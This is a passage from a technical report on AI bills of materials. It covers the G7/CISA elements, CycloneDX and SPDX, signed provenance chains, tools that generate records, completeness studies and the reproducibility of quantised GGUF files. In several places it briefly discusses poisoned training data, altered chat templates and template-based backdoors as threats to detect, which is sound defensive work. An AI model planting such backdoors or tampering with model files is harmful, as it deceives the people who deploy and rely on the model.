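| Metadata | 10 | The SBOM itself | Author's signature, timestamp, "derived from" relationships |
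| System level properties | 9 | The AI system as a whole | List of components, whether the developer improves the model with user data |
| Models | 13 | Each model in the system | Hash value and algorithm, lineage |
| Datasets properties | 10 | Data from the model's whole life cycle | Hash, provenance, other datasets it derives from |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software and hardware that run the system | Libraries and firmware |
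| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures, certifications, policies | Links to known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security and operation | Results of robustness tests |

The guidance fills most of the gaps in an ordinary SBOM. The base model belongs in the description of a model's lineage, and training settings go under the model's properties. Dataset provenance includes where the data came from, how the developer collected, cleaned and labelled it, and, for synthetic data, how the developer made it. An investigator who suspects poisoning would want all of this. The guidance covers evaluation less well, since the performance indicators are about security, uptime and speed, and none of these clearly covers accuracy on a test set.

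The elements that could expose tampering are loosely defined. The model hash can be "the hash of the weights or model file or other model related artifacts", so a company could record only the hashes of its weights. An attacker could then alter the chat template, which the guidance doesn't mention, and the hashes would still match. For datasets, the guidance includes an element for the hash but none for the algorithm used to compute it. It is also written for a single dataset file, while large training sets consist of many.

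The guidance covers lineage even less well. The base model appears as part of a general description, with no separate element for its digest, so a company could follow the guidance closely and tell customers which open model it started from without giving them a way to identify the exact version. For training methods, the guidance suggests a link to documentation, which the developer can change later.

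The working group considered including an element to record how autonomously a system acts, but decided against it. It also writes that an SBOM for AI is not enough on its own and has to feed into other tools, such as vulnerability scanners.

### CycloneDX and SPDX

Neither the G7 nor CISA prescribes a file format, but CISA names two in wide use, CycloneDX and SPDX. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a software security foundation, and has included machine-learning models since version 1.5, in records called ML-BOMs. SPDX is a Linux Foundation project that began with software licences. SPDX (2024) divides version 3.0.1 into nine "profiles". Only the core profile is mandatory, and AI and datasets each have an optional one.

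| Information | CycloneDX 1.7 | SPDX 3.0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A component of type `machine-learning-model` | An `AIPackage` |
| Digest | `hashes` | `verifiedUsing` |
| Individual files | Components inside the model | File elements |
| Base model | `pedigree`, under `ancestors` | A relationship between two packages |
| Training data | `datasets`, described on the spot or as separate components | A `DatasetPackage` |
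| Training settings | Named properties | `hyperparameter`, as pairs of names and values |
| Training process | `formulation`, with tasks, inputs and outputs | `informationAboutTraining`, as free text, or the Build profile |
| Evaluation results | `performanceMetrics`, with optional confidence intervals | `metric`, as pairs of names and values |
| Licence | Optional | One declared and one concluded licence for each model and dataset |

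CycloneDX and SPDX can hold much the same information and differ mainly in structure. A CycloneDX record is a tree with the model at the top, while SPDX describes a network of separate elements and the relationships between them. This makes SPDX convenient when several models share a dataset, and CycloneDX easier to read.

Free text makes datasets hard to trace. Suggested uses of SPDX's *informationAboutTraining* field include describing the training data. If the company wrote only "fine-tuned on support conversations" there, no program could match the entry to dataset `6ef5…`. To allow a match, the company would have to add a dataset package with a digest.

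A chat template can similarly change without changing its CycloneDX record. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, from March 2026, shows how to record the template as a property with the value "ChatML", the name of a common template format. That name stays the same if someone changes `!=` to `==` in the template file. The guide also recommends listing templates as components, which can have digests.

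Both formats allow sparse records. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* requires only the format's name and version for the document as a whole. The SPDX AI Working Group's minimal example, for a model that classifies sentiment, includes a test score and the energy used per answer but no digest, dataset or base model. It also lacks the two licence entries that SPDX's *AI* profile requires.

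A valid format also doesn't guarantee sensible content. A program that checks only the format would accept three flawed examples in OWASP's guide. The first gives the language model Qwen-7B a test score of 58.2 with a confidence interval from 94.28 to 95.72, apparently because the margin of 0.72 was applied to the confidence level of 95% instead of the score. Another gives two different datasets the same name, and a third identifies a base model, Meta's Llama 3.2, without a version or digest.

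SPDX 3.1 is in development, and its first release candidate appeared in January 2026. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026), written by the co-chair of the AI and dataset group, lists changes to the AI and dataset profiles, including more provenance information and closer alignment with the EU AI Act. The number of relationship types rises from 59 to 76. The group's plans for the second release candidate include the security of AI agents.

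### A record for helpdesk-7b

A shortened CycloneDX record for the example model could look like this. The library version and test score are invented, and a complete record would list all the files.

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "metadata": {
    "component": {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "helpdesk-7b",
      "version": "1.0.0",
      "components": [
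        {"type": "data", "name": "weights/part-1.safetensors",
         "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "1a7e…"}]},
        {"type": "file", "name": "chat_template.jinja",
         "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "b7d2…"}]}
      ],
      "pedigree": {"ancestors": [
        {"type": "machine-learning-model", "name": "open base model",
         "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "8d1f…"}]}
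      ]},
      "modelCard": {
        "modelParameters": {
          "task": "text-generation",
          "datasets": [{"ref": "support-conversations"}]
        },
        "quantitativeAnalysis": {"performanceMetrics": [
          {"type": "accuracy on support test set", "value": "91%"}
        ]},
        "properties": [
          {"name": "cdx:ai-ml:model:hyperparameter:learning_rate",
           "value": "0.00002"}
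        ]
      }
    }
  },
  "components": [
    {"type": "data", "bom-ref": "support-conversations",
     "name": "support conversations",
     "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "6ef5…"}]},
    {"type": "library", "name": "transformers", "version": "5.1.0"}
  ]
}
```

The model's `components` list covers its files, and `pedigree` names the model it came from. The entry under `datasets` points to the support conversations, which are listed with the software library at the end of the record. CycloneDX lets the company declare the list of files complete. If it does, a customer who finds an extra Python file in the download will know that something is wrong.

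The record doesn't contain the root digest `d40b…`. The company can link the two by placing the whole record inside an in-toto statement that has `d40b…` as its subject, then signing the statement.

The company can search its bills of materials for the digest of a poisoned dataset, as it can with package manifests. A manifest covers only data inside the package, but a bill of materials can also list the base model and data that the company keeps private or somebody else holds.

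### Model cards and provenance statements

Model cards, AI SBOMs and provenance statements serve different purposes, though their contents overlap and CycloneDX has a `modelCard` section. A model card describes for human readers what a model is for, how well it works and where it fails. An AI SBOM lists components in a form that software can search and compare. A provenance statement describes the process that turned particular inputs into a particular model.

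A model card usually has no digests, so it can accompany any set of files, including those in the fake OpenAI repository. If the attackers had copied an AI SBOM with digests, the digests would not have matched their files. They could have written a new SBOM, but they could not have signed it as OpenAI.

The line between an AI SBOM and provenance is less clear, because CycloneDX's `formulation` section and SPDX's Build profile can both list the hardware, software and steps of a training run. The important distinction is who supplied the information. The company may fill in the training section afterwards, or the training platform may generate and sign it, as in systems like AIBoMGen.

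### TAIBOM and trust between components

Helpdesk-7b's record says that the company used dataset `6ef5…`, but it doesn't include a statement from whoever made the dataset. Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025), in *TAIBOM*, propose a "Trusted AI Bill of Materials" in which every component has a signed record of its own and points to the components it came from. For helpdesk-7b, the chain would look like this:

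1. The provider of the support conversations signs a record with their digest, source, licence and time of access. A `DataPack` groups several such datasets.
2. The training code gets a signed record that refers to an ordinary SBOM of its libraries and their known vulnerabilities.
3. A `TrainedSystem` record links the data pack to the training code. The trained weights get a record too, as does the configuration that goes with them.
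4. An `InferenceSystem` record combines the configuration with the code that runs the model for customers.

A customer starts with the running system and follows the links back, checking a signature and digest at each step. If the weights on the server have changed, the check fails at the weights. If the dataset has changed since its provider signed it, the check fails at the dataset, even if the company's own records are in order.

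The links can also be followed in the other direction. When someone discovers a flaw in a library, the company can find the training code that used it, then the models that code produced, then the systems running those models. An ordinary SBOM of the final product probably wouldn't show the connection, because the training library isn't part of the product.

Every link is only as reliable as its signer. Safronov and colleagues point out that "trusted" doesn't mean "secure" and that their design assumes dataset providers are honest. They list detecting data poisoning as one of its uses, but the digests reveal only changes made after signing.

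They also have no procedure yet for withdrawing trust. If the provider later finds that a signed dataset was poisoned, the links show which models are affected, but the old signatures remain valid.

For datasets of many terabytes, Safronov and colleagues suggest hashing and signing only a sample of the data blocks. This would weaken the protection considerably. If the sample contains a random 1% of the blocks and an attacker alters ten blocks without knowing which are in the sample, the chance that the sample misses all ten is about 0.99¹⁰, or 90%. An attacker who knows which blocks are in the sample can avoid them. Reading and hashing the data also takes more time than signing it, and training has to read the data anyway.

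Safronov and colleagues compare TAIBOM with other formats but understate what those formats can do. They write that SPDX has no schema for datasets, although version 3.0.1 has a profile for them, and that CycloneDX cannot model workflows, although it has `formulation`. A company could build similar links with either format by signing its records and including the digests of all inputs. TAIBOM's contribution is to make the links and signatures part of the design. The paper reports no measurements, so the effort needed to maintain these links is unknown.

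### Voluntary guidance and law

The G7 and CISA documents are both voluntary. Several laws require related information, and some require an ordinary SBOM.

| Rule | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | An SBOM in the technical documentation of products with digital elements | Main duties apply from 11 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical documentation and information for the organisations using the system | Not yet in effect in June 2026 |
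| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation for authorities and a public summary of the training content | Applies since 2 August 2025 |
| US medical device law, section 524B | An SBOM for "cyber devices" that need approval | In force since March 2023 |
| US connected vehicle rule | Proof of supply-chain checks, which may take the form of an SBOM | In force since March 2025 |
| US federal purchasing | No general SBOM requirement; agencies decide according to risk | Since January 2026 |

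None of these rules requires an AI SBOM by name. The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest in form, since it requires an SBOM covering at least a product's top-level dependencies. If the company sold helpdesk-7b as a product in the EU, it would have to list Transformers. But the act defines an SBOM as a record of the components included in a product's software, which doesn't obviously cover conversations the company used only for training.

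The AI Act comes closer in content. For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, Annex IV requires developers to describe the training data, its provenance, how they labelled and cleaned it, and any pre-trained systems they used. It doesn't require digests or a machine-readable list. Most of these duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (June 2026) describes the duties as binding "once in effect" and suggests that following the G7 guidance could help companies meet them. A customer support model like helpdesk-7b would not normally count as high-risk.

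In the United States, the strongest SBOM requirement applies to medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can refuse to accept an application with an inadequate SBOM. The law covers commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software, so a manufacturer whose device contains an AI model must list the software around the model but apparently not the data used to develop it.

In January 2026, the White House budget office withdrew memoranda that had told federal agencies to obtain security declarations from software suppliers and, where appropriate, SBOMs. Each agency now decides for itself whether to require them. The law firm Morgan Lewis still expects customers to write the G7's voluntary AI SBOM elements into contracts and security questionnaires. A supplier could therefore have to provide an AI SBOM under a contract even though no law requires one.

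### Trade secrets and help for attackers

Developers have reason to object to detailed lists, because training data and settings are among their most valuable secrets. A record of cleaning steps, suppliers and base models could save a competitor months of work. Regulators have given way to this concern before. The US Commerce Department originally wanted importers and carmakers covered by its connected vehicle rule to submit a bill of materials every year. After commenters raised concerns that the information was sensitive, it let the companies keep their documentation and provide it on request.

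Limiting access solves part of the problem. CISA allows access controls as long as authorised recipients can share the SBOM among themselves and load it into security tools. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't require manufacturers to publish their SBOMs. In CycloneDX, a company can mark a dataset as private and give an address that only authorised people can open, or put the training details in a separate document. The company behind helpdesk-7b could publish the list of files and show the dataset entries only to customers under contract.

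A company could also publish a dataset's digest but not its name. The digest doesn't reveal the contents of a private file, but a competitor could identify a public dataset by hashing well-known candidates and looking for a match. To prevent this, the company could publish *H*(*r* ‖ *d*), where *d* is the dataset and *r* a long random number, and give *r* only to auditors. But then nobody else could use the digest to check whether the model was trained on a dataset later found to be poisoned.

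When a company leaves information out of an SBOM, CISA wants it to state whether it doesn't know the information or is withholding it. A company that claims not to know something it is withholding would therefore be making a false statement. The company should also give recipients a way to ask about withheld security information. Customers may treat an SBOM that lacks essential details as incomplete.

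The other worry is that these lists help attackers. An attacker who knows that a service runs Transformers 5.1.0 knows which flaw to try. The G7's security cluster includes protective measures such as input filters, which an attacker could then plan around. If a developer regularly collects new data from websites named in the bill of materials, an attacker can see where to plant poisoned text for the next version.

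For models that anyone can download, hiding the software list achieves little, because attackers can inspect the files. Defenders gain more from the list than attackers do, because they may have hundreds of systems to check after a flaw becomes known, while an attacker needs only one vulnerable system. The objection is stronger for hosted services, whose software outsiders can't see, and for lists of data sources and protective measures. In those cases, there is good reason to show the sensitive parts only to customers and auditors.

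If the company restricts access to dataset entries and a dataset provider later announces that `6ef5…` contains planted conversations, only customers with the full record can check for themselves whether helpdesk-7b used it. The others have to wait for the company to tell them.

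## Generating AI bills of materials and how complete they are

A customer who searches an AI SBOM for dataset `6ef5…` will find it only if somebody entered it. Writing these records by hand is slow and error-prone, so people have built tools that generate them. Some tools read a model's published repository after release. They work for any public model without the developer's help, but they can only repeat what the developer published. Others collect the information while the developer builds the model. These can record the files that the training actually used, but the developer has to set them up beforehand.

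### Reading a published repository

The OWASP AIBOM Generator is an open-source tool for models on Hugging Face. Its makers introduced it at a security conference in 2025 and had donated it to OWASP by December, according to OWASP's *Evolving AI Transparency* (2025). It works in four steps:

1. The user enters a model's name, such as `google-bert/bert-base-uncased`, or its web address.
2. The generator fetches the repository's metadata, model card, configuration and licence.
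3. It sorts what it finds into CycloneDX fields and writes them to a JSON file.
4. It counts how many of the expected fields contain something and gives the record a completeness score out of 100.

Suppose the company published helpdesk-7b on Hugging Face. The generator could list the support conversations only if the model card's metadata named them, even though the company's engineers know which data they used. The command-line version also lets users enter the model's name, version and manufacturer themselves, so someone could generate a record for Google's BERT that names a different company as its manufacturer.

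*ALOHA* (D'Avino, Nocera and colleagues, 2025) describes a research tool that does the same job. It requests a model's metadata and model card from Hugging Face, looks up every dataset listed in the metadata, and copies the results into a CycloneDX record. Model cards make this difficult because authors choose their own headings. Among the 10,000 most downloaded models, 699 had a section called "Uses", as in Hugging Face's template, but 1,189 had one called "Usage". The researchers therefore matched common alternative headings to the template's sections by hand.

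ALOHA was tested in February 2025 on 312 models, chosen at random from the 1,643 with at least 100 downloads and 100 likes. The test covered 12 fields per model, and ALOHA filled 2,274 of the 3,744 fields (60.74%). It always found the authors and usually the licence, but it found datasets for only 28.21% of the models.

The researchers then read the model cards to find out why the other fields were empty. For 77.62% of the empty fields, the information was nowhere in the card. For 21.56%, it was in a section that ALOHA didn't search, and for the rest, the model's author had restricted access to the card. A better tool could therefore fill about a fifth of the empty fields, but most can be filled only if the models' authors add the missing information.

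The share of filled fields also depends on which fields a tool tries to fill. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) reports that, for other developers' models, one organisation could automatically fill 40% of the fields in a different list, written for SPDX.

### The study of 97,940 models

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran the OWASP generator on a much larger set. They collected 2,942,466 public model records from Hugging Face and kept the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, about 3.3% of the total. They excluded the rest because low download counts give little evidence that anyone uses a model, and because generating bills of materials for millions of models would have taken too long.

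They used the generator's own completeness score, which divides the fields into five categories. If category *i* has *n*ᵢ fields, a record fills *f*ᵢ of them, and the category's weight is *w*ᵢ, then:

Score = *P* × (*w*₁ × *f*₁/*n*₁ + … + *w*₅ × *f*₅/*n*₅)

The factor *P* is a penalty for missing fields. A record loses 10% of its score if it lacks two or three fields that the tool classes as critical, and 20% if it lacks four or more. It loses another 5% if it lacks five or more "important" fields.

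The mean score was 54.31 out of 100. The table shows the mean coverage of each category and the points this contributes before penalties.

| Category | Weight | Mean coverage | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.00 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40.00% | 8.00 |
| Basic component information | 20 | 81.75% | 16.35 |
| Model-card documentation | 30 | 19.51% | 5.85 |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% | 6.80 |
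| Total | 100 | | 57.00 |

A 5% penalty reduces 57.0 to 54.2, close to the reported mean. The small remaining difference would fit if about one record in twenty had not been penalized.

The perfect result for required fields is unrelated to the models, because the generator itself fills in these fields with the name and version of the format, a serial number and the version of the record. It also gives every record a name and a type, and almost every record a link back to Hugging Face. As a result, no model scored below 46.60, and the average score was less than eight points higher.

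The highest score was 68.70, which 269 models reached. Many were GGUF conversions of well-known models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, so even the best-scoring records often describe a copy that someone other than the original developer published.

Licences appeared in 73.14% of the records and datasets in 39.35%. Models that cited a research paper were more likely to name their datasets: 64.93% did so, compared with 35.35% of the others. Some of the study's other results differ sharply from ALOHA's:

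| Information in the record | ALOHA, 312 models | OWASP generator, 97,940 models |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | 91.03% | 73.14% |
| Datasets | 28.21% | 39.35% |
| Description | 42.95% | 0.22%, not counting placeholders |
| Intended uses | 24.68% | 0% |
| Test results | 13.14% | 0% |
| Energy use or other environmental data | 0.64% | 0.02% |

The samples differ, and models with at least 100 likes may have better model cards. But it is implausible that none of the nearly 98,000 models states its intended use. The OWASP generator probably missed much of this information or put it in other fields. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its extraction method may affect which fields appear. The score therefore depends on the generator as well as the model cards.

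### Complete records can be false

The score measures whether fields are filled in, not whether their content is true or useful. Nearly all the records had a description, for example, but only 211 descriptions were more than placeholder text. The generator would probably have given OpenAI's Privacy Filter and its fake similar scores, because their model cards were nearly identical. The fields Erfan and colleagues report on also include neither file digests nor the base model, so a customer couldn't use them to detect an altered file or find out which model another one came from.

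To measure a bill of materials' accuracy, researchers need a correct list to compare it with. *Beyond Compliance* (2026), a study of ordinary SBOM tools, used lists compiled by hand. GitHub's tool reported more components than Microsoft's for Python and Java projects, but Microsoft's missed fewer real components and reported fewer wrong ones. Compiling such a list for an AI model would be harder, because outsiders usually can't see which data the developer used.

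Outsiders can sometimes check which base model a model was built from. Hugging Face has a field for this, but developers don't have to fill it in and the site doesn't verify their entries. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an earlier measurement that more than 60% of the models on the site name no parent, though some of these have none because their developers trained them from scratch. It also cites the Llama3-V project, which turned out in June 2024 to be largely a copy of another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. A tool that reads only what developers write about their own model can't detect this kind of copying.

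The tool modelDNA identifies a model's base model by comparing samples of their weights. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned model still resembles its base. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the tool needs to download only 100 to 300 MB of about 15 GB. In a test that compared 15 models with eight possible base models, it ranked the right base first for all 13 models that had one among the eight, and it raised no false alarms for the other 107 pairs. It can't detect that a model was trained on another model's answers, because the two don't share weights.

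False entries may be rarer than missing ones. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) reports no contradictions between a model's configuration file and its model card when both named a parent model. But both files usually come from the same publisher, who could put the same false name in each.

### Why records go stale

A correct record can become wrong later. Suppose the company fine-tunes helpdesk-7b again every month on new support conversations. Each round changes the weights and their digests, but the AI SBOM still describes the old version until somebody replaces it. A customer can detect the mismatch if the AI SBOM includes digests of the weights, but not if it gives only the names of the model and its datasets.

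The problem gets worse when other people build on the model. Someone who fine-tunes helpdesk-7b and copies its AI SBOM leaves out their own data. If they write a new one instead, they may leave out the company's data, which still affects how the model behaves.

Merging creates longer chains. People merge models by combining their weights, often as a weighted average:

*W* = *a*₁*W*₁ + *a*₂*W*₂ + … + *a*ₖ*W*ₖ

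where *W*₁ to *W*ₖ are the parents' weights and the shares *a*₁ to *a*ₖ add up to 1. The merged model inherits the effects of all its parents' training data, although the person who merged them may never have seen any of it. A complete record has to identify the exact version of each parent and link to that parent's own record. If one parent has no record, neither the person who merged the models nor their users can fill the gap.

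Bin Adil and Aamir show that an investigator can sometimes work out each parent model's share of a merged model from the weights. For one merge with a published recipe, their estimates were within 0.011 of the true values. But the method only works if the investigator already has likely parents to compare, and it doesn't reveal what data the parents were trained on.

In the policy memo *Driving AI Transparency*, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) call lineage critical for tracing inherited risks but acknowledge that merging and extensive retraining make it hard to document precisely. They want developers to record such gaps as "known unknowns". An investigator could then distinguish a model with no parent models from one whose parents were not recorded.

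### Collecting the facts during the build

A tool that runs during the build can write a new record after every training run, so the record changes whenever the model does. AIBoMGen does this by running the training itself. Vandendriessche and colleagues point out that ALOHA, which doesn't monitor training, can't detect a substituted model or unreported data processing.

*AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues, 2026), a separate tool from AIBoMGen, lets developers keep their own training code. It uses MLflow, a program that logs the settings and results of training runs, and copies these logs into an SPDX record. It also adds information from GitHub, Kaggle and Hugging Face. If one source lacks a field, AIGen checks the next. For fields that need prose, such as the model's limitations, a language model writes a summary from the code and documentation.

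The researchers added MLflow to eight open-source projects and rated the 124 fields that AIGen produced. They judged 59% perfect and another 32% good, meaning that only minor details were missing. Settings and test results copied from the logs were consistently perfect. The language model sometimes invented details, and describing limitations often required knowledge that was not in the project's files. A completeness score would count an invented limitation the same as a real one, because both fill the field.

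*Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that combines automatic capture with signing and validation. The framework is designed for trusted research environments, which are secure facilities where researchers analyse sensitive data such as health records. These are different from trusted execution environments. The framework adds fields to CycloneDX 1.5 for the source of the training data, the settings in use and the digests of the model, its container and the results.

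Small programs that follow fixed rules collect the information:

1. Before a job starts, one program lists the installed software.
2. During the job, another logs the libraries and models that actually load.
3. A third records the model's architecture, number of parameters, settings and digest.
4. A fourth looks up each software component in public databases of known vulnerabilities.
5. The last hashes the job's results and ties them to the record with a Merkle tree.

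The framework then checks the record's format, adds a timestamp and signs it. The second step addresses a known weakness of SBOM tools. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) attributes many of their errors to reading only source code and package lists, which can miss components that a program loads while running.

Radanliev and colleagues report these results:

| Test | Result |
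|---|---|
| Checking the format of 25 records | Detected all errors |
| Rebuilding software environments in four research environments | 98.7% match |
| Finding known vulnerabilities in 17 workflows with 6,520 components | 181 vulnerabilities; 96.2% precision and 91.4% recall |
| Staff time for each check | 41 minutes instead of 110 |

These precision and recall figures mean that about one in 26 reported matches was wrong and that the framework missed about one in 12 real matches. The misses were mainly due to undocumented components and unclear version numbers. The framework marks components it can't identify as unverifiable, so users can at least see where the record is uncertain.

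These were controlled tests that replayed typical jobs, and they mostly concern software, which an ordinary SBOM also covers. The paper lists the completeness of the captured information as one of its measures but gives no figure for it. The paper's validation code is also less strict than the first result suggests. It accepts any text in place of a digest and doesn't require a signature. It would also accept the paper's example record, which gives the model's type as `ai-model`, a type that doesn't exist in CycloneDX.

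Signing an AI SBOM doesn't correct false entries. Validation can find missing or badly formatted entries, and it can also find stale records if it hashes the model's files. The company could set up its release system to generate a new AI SBOM whenever a weight file changes, and to block the model's release until all the digests match. The system still wouldn't detect that an engineer had entered the wrong source for the support conversations.

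### Use in incident response

Supporters of AI SBOMs often mention incident response, which means finding and repairing the damage after an attack or a newly discovered flaw. The sources discussed here give no evidence that an organisation has used an AI SBOM to handle a real incident. OWASP says that its generator supports incident response, and in December 2025 it was writing a handbook that would cover the subject. Friedman and Leiserson list quick responses to new vulnerabilities among the goals but describe practical implementation as "nascent". They know of more than one major contractor that claims to keep AI SBOMs internally. Radanliev and colleagues leave studies of how organisations use the records to future work.

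The OWASP generator's web page shows a count of 3,085 generated records, about one for every thousand models on Hugging Face. The count gives a rough idea of how much people use the tool, though it may leave out records they generated on their own computers.

Records like those in the study of 97,940 models would be of limited help in an incident. If investigators discovered that a public dataset contained planted text, they could search the records for its name, but about 61% of the records name no dataset. To rule out the models those records describe, the investigators would have to ask the developers, some of whom may no longer know which data they used.

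## Converted and quantised models

Even a complete and accurate record of helpdesk-7b would describe only the files that the company released. Many people would run a converted version instead, because the original weights are 14 GB. Someone, often a volunteer with no connection to the company, converts the model into a single GGUF file and shrinks it by quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits.

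### How quantisation works

People often convert models with llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models on ordinary computers. A script first copies the weights, settings, tokenizer and chat template into a GGUF file, typically at 16 bits per weight. A separate tool then quantises the weights. Its documentation, llama.cpp's *quantize*, lists the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 at 32.1 GB with 32 bits per weight and 4.9 GB in a common format called Q4_K_M. The Q4_K_M version also generates text faster, at about 72 tokens (pieces of text) per second, compared with 29 at 16 bits.

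The tool divides the weights into small blocks and chooses a scale *s* for each block. It then replaces every weight *w* with a small whole number *q*, and the program running the model uses *s* × *q* in place of *w*. With a scale of 0.08, for example, the weights 0.11, −0.32 and 0.24 become 1, −4 and 3. Multiplying these by the scale gives 0.08, −0.32 and 0.24, so the first weight has changed slightly. In simplified form, the tool looks for the scale that minimises the total error in the block:

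*c*₁(*w*₁ − *s* *q*₁)² + *c*₂(*w*₂ − *s* *q*₂)² + … + *c*ₙ(*w*ₙ − *s* *q*ₙ)²

The factors *c*₁ to *c*ₙ make errors in some weights count more than errors in others. They come from an importance matrix, an optional file of statistics that the converter collects by running the model on sample text.

A model's weights are arranged in several hundred tables, called tensors, and Q4_K_M uses more bits per weight for some tensors than for others. For Llama 3.1, the average is 4.89 bits per weight rather than 4. At that rate, helpdesk-7b would shrink from 14 GB to about 4.3 GB.

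### Whose signature covers the converted file

Suppose a volunteer publishes a Q4_K_M version of helpdesk-7b with the invented digest `5f2e…`. This digest matches none of the seven files listed in the company's OMS signature. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) explains that a GGUF file stores the chat template in its metadata. So even if the volunteer copied the template faithfully, a user has no separate file to compare with the signed digest `b7d2…`.

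Signed test results for a model don't apply to its quantised version, because quantisation can change the model's answers. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports 51.4% accuracy on a general knowledge test for a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 and 58.9% for the 16-bit version, although the two runs also used different context window sizes.

The volunteer's signature would prove who published `5f2e…`, but not that the file came from the company's weights. To show that the conversion was faithful, somebody has to repeat it and compare the results, or use trusted hardware to record it.

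A developer can convert its own models instead of leaving the work to a third party. IBM's *gguf* documents a public pipeline that converts Granite models, checks that each result runs and publishes it under IBM's account. It also lists the software versions used for most models, such as llama.cpp release b9850 for Granite 4.2. If IBM also signed these files, users would have to trust only IBM. A volunteer has published another GGUF version of the 3-billion-parameter Granite 4.2, made with llama.cpp release b10603. Two honest converters using different releases can produce different files from the same model, so a difference between their digests is not evidence of tampering.

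### The inputs to a conversion

Liu and Tsai describe quantisation as a function *T* that produces the file *Q*:

*Q* = *T*(*W*, *θ*, *C*, *M*; *E*)

- *W* is the full-precision weights.
- *θ* is the recipe, which sets the format of each tensor.
- *C* is the calibration input, meaning the importance matrix, if the converter used one.
- *M* is everything in the file besides the weights, such as the tokenizer, chat template and other metadata.
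- *E* is the environment: the release of llama.cpp, the compiler that turned its source code into a program, the type of processor and the settings for arithmetic.

An outsider who has all five should be able to produce *Q* again, bit for bit. Liu and Tsai call the share of files for which the published information is sufficient the independent verifiability rate (IVR):

IVR = number of files an outsider can rebuild bit for bit / number of files examined

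### Results for 198 popular repositories

In August 2026, Liu and Tsai selected the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. Two had no GGUF weight file, which left 198 from 61 publishers. They examined the metadata in one file from each repository by downloading only the first 8 to 16 MB. They checked whether the source weights and any importance matrix were available, and whether the converter had recorded the software version and environment.

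None of the 198 repositories passed, so the IVR was zero. Of these, 148 lacked only the record of the version and environment. The other 50 also lacked the source weights or the importance matrix. The count of 148 is generous because it includes repositories whose source weights are available only from the declared base model's repository, which is the wrong source for a fine-tuned model. Only 111 repositories met the requirements for weights and importance matrix with their own full-precision file.

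A rate of zero is unsurprising because the GGUF format has no field for the environment. Converters could have described it in their model cards. Nineteen cards gave the llama.cpp release, but none gave the compiler, processor type or arithmetic settings. The census therefore measures what converters disclose and does not test whether their files can be rebuilt.

Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight quantised files from four repositories, all by one volunteer who discloses more than most. The models were Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Qwen3.5 in three smaller sizes. Each had a Q4_K_M file and a larger file in the 8-bit format Q8_0. From the model cards alone, they could rebuild one file, the 8-bit version of Qwen2.5.

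Two settings missing from the cards explained most of the failures:

- **The recipe for each tensor.** The volunteer had departed from the standard Q4_K_M recipe, for example by leaving some tensors of the Qwen3.5 models at 32 bits. With the standard recipe, 260 of 335 tensors in the smallest model matched. With the volunteer's recipe, all 335 did.
- **Floating-point contraction.** This compiler setting lets a processor round once instead of twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third.

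With both settings right, seven of the eight files matched on x86, the processor type in most servers. The standard x86 build already had contraction off, so the improvement came from the recipe. On arm64, the type in Apple's recent computers, five matched. Two more differed in a single tensor, where all-zero blocks had different bytes but the same numerical values.

Only the Q4_K_M version of Qwen2.5 matched on neither processor type. The llama.cpp release that produced it is compiled to suit the exact processor of the build machine, which the volunteer hadn't recorded. The researchers tried six configurations and matched at most 170 of 339 tensors.

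Three of the rebuilt files were among the 198 in the census, so someone willing to guess the missing settings can rebuild at least 3 of the 198. Nobody has measured the success rate for the whole set.

### One compiler setting

A processor that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers for 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. Without contraction, it rounds the product from 5.6088 to 5.61, then subtracts 5.60 and gets 0.01. With contraction, it subtracts 5.60 from the unrounded product, rounds once and gets 0.0088. When two possible scales for a block are almost equally good, a difference like this can change which one the tool picks, and that choice can change all the numbers in the block.

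Liu and Tsai quantised the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on an Apple M4 computer and an x86 Linux machine. Using the standard builds of llama.cpp, the two machines produced different results for three of four formats. The results were identical for all four when floating-point contraction was turned off.

Turning it off hardly affected quality. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 10.744 to 10.750, or 0.06%, which is too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers tested this on one model in one format. In July, others submitted a proposal to make the setting standard in llama.cpp, and it was still open in September 2026.

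The quantisation setting doesn't determine the importance matrix. Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same sample text and got values that differed by a median of about 0.005%. Quantising with their version changed 141 of 335 tensors. A converter therefore has to publish the importance matrix itself, not just name the sample text.

### Why an approximate match is not enough

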